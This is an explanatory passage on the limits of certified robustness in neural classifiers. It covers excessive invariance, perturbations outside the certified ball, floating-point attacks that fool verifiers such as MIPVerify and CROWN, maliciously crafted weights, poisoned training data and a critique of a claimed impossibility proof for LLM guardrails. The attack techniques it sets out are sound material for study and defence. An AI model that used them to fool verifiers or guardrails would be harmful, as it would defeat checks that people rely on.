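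These changes were unlimited in size, so they don't conflict with any certificate. The later paper *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studied the connection with stability. One of its examples has two classes of points in 500 dimensions, on spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. If a point on the inner sphere has zeros in all ten ignored coordinates, adding 0.83 to one of them moves the point to the outer sphere, since $1^2 + 0.83^2 \approx 1.3^2$, but the classifier still measures a distance of 1. A search for small changes that alter the prediction would never reveal this error.

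Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) showed that such errors can occur inside a certified ball. They altered MNIST digits under an $\ell_\infty$ budget to try to turn each one into a different digit. An automated method blended each digit with the most similar training image from another class, after small rotations and shifts. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

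| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Automated changes | Changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested the digits altered at a budget of 0.4 on a network that other researchers had trained and certified in 2019. The network's certified accuracy at that budget was 87%. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automated examples, but its labels matched people's for only 63% of them. On the 50 handmade examples, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time.

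The certificates were mathematically correct, so if a digit can become a different digit within the certified radius, a certificate for the original label proves that the network misclassifies the new digit. People could make such a change for 88% of a random sample of digits that they altered by hand. A classifier that always agreed with people could therefore have a certified accuracy of at most about 12% at this budget, so a score of 87% is evidence of error.

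This result also suggests that the distances between classes in a data set can overstate how large a certified radius should be. The distances that Huster and colleagues measured seem to allow a certified radius of 0.49 for 95% of MNIST images, but MNIST contains few faint or grey digits, which lie between the classes and which people can still read. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 54/255 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people. The customary budget of 8/255 is well below 25/255, though some defences aim for 32/255.

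### Why no radius avoids both errors

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true class. A certified radius above $\varepsilon^*(x)$ guarantees an error. A smaller radius avoids this error but leaves some larger changes uncovered. Many of these may be harmless, and the network may still be too sensitive to them. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, an $\ell_2$ change of 19 can replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is hardly visible.

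A perfect measure of distance would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

They also explain how ordinary tests can fail to detect excessive invariance. In a simplified version of their example, an input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first is either 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true class. In the collected data, $x_2$ is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as $x_1$ in 95% of examples. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ is 95% accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its predictions. But moving $x_1$ from 0.5 to −0.1 changes the true class while the prediction stays the same. Test data collected in the same way will not reveal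 this fault. For MNIST, they suggest that the number of bright pixels is such a feature, since it helps to predict the digit 8 even after large changes to every pixel.

The trade-off also appeared in adversarially trained networks without certificates. The networks agreed with people less often about digits whose class had changed as the training budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images improved agreement, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

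The problem is less pressing for the Lipschitz networks with the best current certified results on photographs. Their $\ell_2$ radii are at most 1 on ImageNet, far below the change of 19 that replaced the goldfinch. The problem would become more serious if researchers made those radii much larger.

### Changes outside the ball

Attackers don't have to keep to the norm the defender chose. Raising every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 20 on the 0–255 scale makes the photograph slightly lighter, but the change has an $\ell_2$ norm of 4.3, about 31 times the radius of 36/255. Bastounis and colleagues describe attacks that don't need to be invisible, such as small printed stickers, patterned sheets of paper on clothing, and coloured spectacles that fool facial recognition, all of which change a small part of the image a great deal.

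A certified label can still be wrong. In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein altered photographs in ways that were large in norm but left them looking natural. Certified classifiers mislabelled these photographs and issued certificates for the wrong labels.

The one-input network from earlier shows why this doesn't contradict the proofs. It predicts cat at $x = 0.9$ and dog at $x = 0.2$, and its output is flat below 0.5. An attacker who moves the input from 0.9 to 0.2 gets a prediction of dog with a certified radius of 0.3. The certificate is correct, but it covers only inputs within 0.3 of 0.2, which excludes the original input of 0.9. A system that receives only the altered input can't tell from the certificate whether someone has tampered with the input.

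A defender could try to certify against several kinds of change, but would have to anticipate them. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) prove in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* that anticipating them can be essential. In a simple version of their construction, each input consists of three encrypted copies of its label, and each copy needs a different, very long key to decrypt. The distance measure that limits the attacker rules out changing two of the copies but leaves the third unprotected.

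If the designer knows the distance before training, the model only needs to store the key to one protected copy. But if the attacker chooses the distance afterwards, they can pick one that leaves the only copy the model can read unprotected, and replace that copy with an encryption of the opposite label. A model that stores all three keys can resist this attack by taking a majority vote, but it has to be three times as large.

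The general theorem uses $n$ encrypted copies. An attacker who chooses the distance after training can fool every efficient classifier whose model is less than $n/2$ times as large as one that suffices for a known distance. For $n = 10{,}000$, this is a factor of 5,000, although the paper's numerical example gives only 250. Thus, even if a compact model can be robust to each distance separately, there may be no single compact model that is robust to whichever distance the attacker picks. The task is artificial and relies on cryptographic assumptions, so the theorem doesn't show that photographs are this difficult.

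### Rounding errors

Proofs of robustness usually assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every calculation. The certified radius for a margin of 1.2 and a Lipschitz constant of 3 is $1.2/(3\sqrt2) = 0.28284\ldots$, which the earlier examples round to 0.283. A perturbation of size 0.2829 is smaller than the rounded radius but larger than the true one, so the proof doesn't cover it.

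Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. They used MIPVerify, a verifier meant to decide exactly whether any change within a set size limit alters a prediction. They darkened images until they reached the boundary between those the verifier accepts and those it rejects, then searched the permitted changes for one that made the network misclassify the image when it was run. They did this for 32 images from each of two data sets, on five implementations of the same network calculations.

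| Implementation | MNIST failures | CIFAR-10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Processor, default method | 3 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Graphics card, standard convolution | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Graphics card, Winograd convolution | 7 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

The verifier was wrong in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of those errors. A proof that holds for a network on one machine can therefore fail for the same weights on another.

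Looser proofs are somewhat protected from this problem. CROWN, a verifier that uses approximate bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. The attack also depended on a final search that changed each pixel by at most 0.0000002 per step. That is about a twenty-thousandth of the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an 8-bit image file, so saving the successful images in that format would probably undo the attack.

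In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked certified radii and found perturbations inside the computed radius that changed the prediction for more than 50% of random linear classifiers and in up to 15% of cases for an MNIST neural network. In these tests, they also used ordinary rounded arithmetic to measure the size of the perturbation. When they used a strict upper bound on the size instead, the attack still succeeded, but less often.

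Subtracting a small safety allowance from the radius does not reliably fix the problem. Jin and colleagues found rounding errors from $10^{-13}$ to $10^3$, depending on the data and the model, and some attacks still succeeded after the radius was reduced by 0.1. Their solution is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up. In the example above, $\sqrt2$ lies between 1.414 and 1.415, so $3\sqrt2$ is at most 4.245. The radius is then at least $1.2/4.245$, which rounds down to 0.282. This is slightly too small, but safe. The margin and the Lipschitz constant also need intervals, because the computer has rounded them too.

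The intervals must also cover the rounding in the network itself, which varies between implementations. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that a verifier's designers state which implementations its proofs apply to. They also describe how to remove the errors completely by restricting every activation to a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight to a multiple of $s_1$. Each exact result is then a multiple of $s_0 s_1$, and if rounding errors stay below half this spacing, the computer can recover the exact result by rounding to the nearest multiple. With a spacing of 0.01 and errors of at most 0.001, for instance, the exact value behind a computed 0.4093 must be 0.41.

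### Altered weights and poisoned data

An attacker who can change a network's weights doesn't need to change its inputs. Swapping the cat and dog logits, for example, makes the network label cats as dogs without changing any certified radius. Tests on labelled images would catch this swap, but a more careful attacker could alter the network's answers only for inputs that the tests don't include.

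Checking a network again after it arrives can also fail. Jia and Rinard considered an organisation that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. They built a network with weights chosen to exploit rounding so that CROWN certified it wrongly, and they found adversarial inputs for it on all five implementations. They note that the supplier could rescale the output to make the scores look normal.

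Poisoning attacks alter the training data. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to a training set and labels them as speed-limit signs. If the sticker covers 25 pixels of a colour image and changes each of their 75 numbers by 0.5, the versions of a photograph with and without the sticker are 4.3 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm. A network can then have a certified radius of 36/255 around both versions while giving the correct label to the one without the sticker and the attacker's label to the one with it. Training a network to be stable doesn't prevent this, because the two balls of that radius are far apart.

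In *Security of AI/ML*, Furon (2024) lists three things to protect: the training data, the model and the inputs it receives in use. For each, he considers confidentiality, privacy, integrity and traceability, and he counts 11 relevant combinations. A stability certificate addresses only the integrity of the inputs, and only for small changes.

### What defenders can reply

A correct certificate is still useful despite these limits, because it rules out every attack within its assumptions, including those that nobody has invented yet. Defences without proofs have a much poorer record. Furon cites one paper whose attacks defeated seven defences from a single 2018 conference. He also describes Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, which Nicholas Carlini broke after correcting one line of its code. Mangal and colleagues argue that certification ends this cycle of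 proposed and broken defences for norm-bounded attacks, and that resisting such attacks is necessary for security but not sufficient.

The reply is strongest where the permitted changes have a clear physical or technical meaning. If a sensor's error has a known limit, a certificate with that radius covers every reading error, whether or not an attacker caused it. For photographs, the link between a norm and what an attacker can actually do is much weaker.

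Defenders can also fit the radius to the task, which partly addresses excessive invariance. The human study on MNIST shows that an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.4 is far too large, and that even 0.3 is too large for at least a fifth of the digits. A defender could ask people to find the smallest meaningful change to each of a sample of inputs and set the radius below it, using a different radius for each class if necessary. This would avoid certifying known errors, but it wouldn't make the network respond correctly to larger changes. People may also miss the smallest meaningful change, just as attacks may miss the nearest adversarial example.

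### Accidents and adversaries

In *SAIDA Security of AI for Defense Applications*, Furon distinguishes three properties of a classifier. It generalizes if it works on new data that resemble its training data, is robust if it also works on noisy data, and is secure if it works on data that someone has altered on purpose. Furon warns that robustness "gives a false sense of Security."

A worst-case certificate goes further than robustness in this sense, because it covers small changes whether they are accidental or deliberate. The distinction matters more for statistical certificates, which Furon's own group developed as a faster alternative to formal proof. Their method estimates the probability $p$ that a random change within a ball alters the prediction, and issues a certificate if $p$ is below a threshold such as $10^{-30}$.

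That is strong evidence against accidents but not against an attacker. Suppose an ImageNet image lies only a tenth of the ball's radius from a flat decision boundary. By Sutton and colleagues' bound, the probability that a random change crosses the boundary is below $10^{-328}$, so the image would easily pass the test. But an attacker who knows the right direction can cross it with a tenth of the permitted change. The difference also appeared in practice when Furon's group tested 225 properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with a threshold of $10^{-50}$. Their method certified nine that a formal verifier had rejected.

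### The NIST proof

In June 2026, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, bases the proof on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. The argument has three steps:

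1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. For any number $n$, only finitely many computer programs are at most $n$ bits long. Infinitely many forbidden prompts are therefore too complex for any of these programs to print.

2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof that some forbidden prompt is this complex. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and print the prompt.

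3. The search program has a fixed part and a part that stores $n$, which takes only about 20 bits when $n$ is a million. For large $n$, the program is therefore shorter than $n$ bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program of that length can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

The unprovable statements are about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing how complex it is. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the argument. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is finite and can't be evaded, though it is useless. The conclusion may well be true of useful guardrails, and the long record of successful jailbreaks supports it, but the proof doesn't establish that either.

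The same record supports NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update guardrails regularly, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

The proof doesn't affect norm-bounded certificates, which the paper never mentions. Incompleteness means that some true statements have no proof, but existing proofs remain valid. Certifying a radius of 0.28 for a margin of 1.2 and a Lipschitz constant of 3 only requires checking that $1.2 > 3\sqrt2 \times 0.28$. Even without a convenient bound, Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent an algorithm from determining whether a ReLU network's prediction is constant within an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ ball. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so an algorithm can in principle always determine this, although the calculation may take far too long.

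### Wording a claim

A defensible claim states everything the proof depends on and the main threats the proof doesn't cover. The table gives a template, with details for the MNIST network that Jia and Rinard tested.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | A network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, adversarially trained, with fixed weights |
| Inputs | MNIST test images |
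| Permitted changes | Up to 0.1 per pixel, by an attacker who may know the weights |
| Result | 94.63% provable robustness |
| Method of proof | MIPVerify, which doesn't fully account for rounding |
| Known failures of the proof | 16 of 160 tests on darkened images, across five implementations |
| Whether the true class can change within the radius | Not tested at 0.1, but automated changes of 0.3 altered the class of 21% of digits in a separate study |
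| Threats not covered | Larger or different changes, altered weights, poisoned training data |

The claim would be that, for 94.63% of MNIST test images, MIPVerify finds that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel makes this network give a wrong answer. This assumes that rounding errors don't matter, that such changes never alter the true digit, and that nobody has tampered with the weights or the training data.
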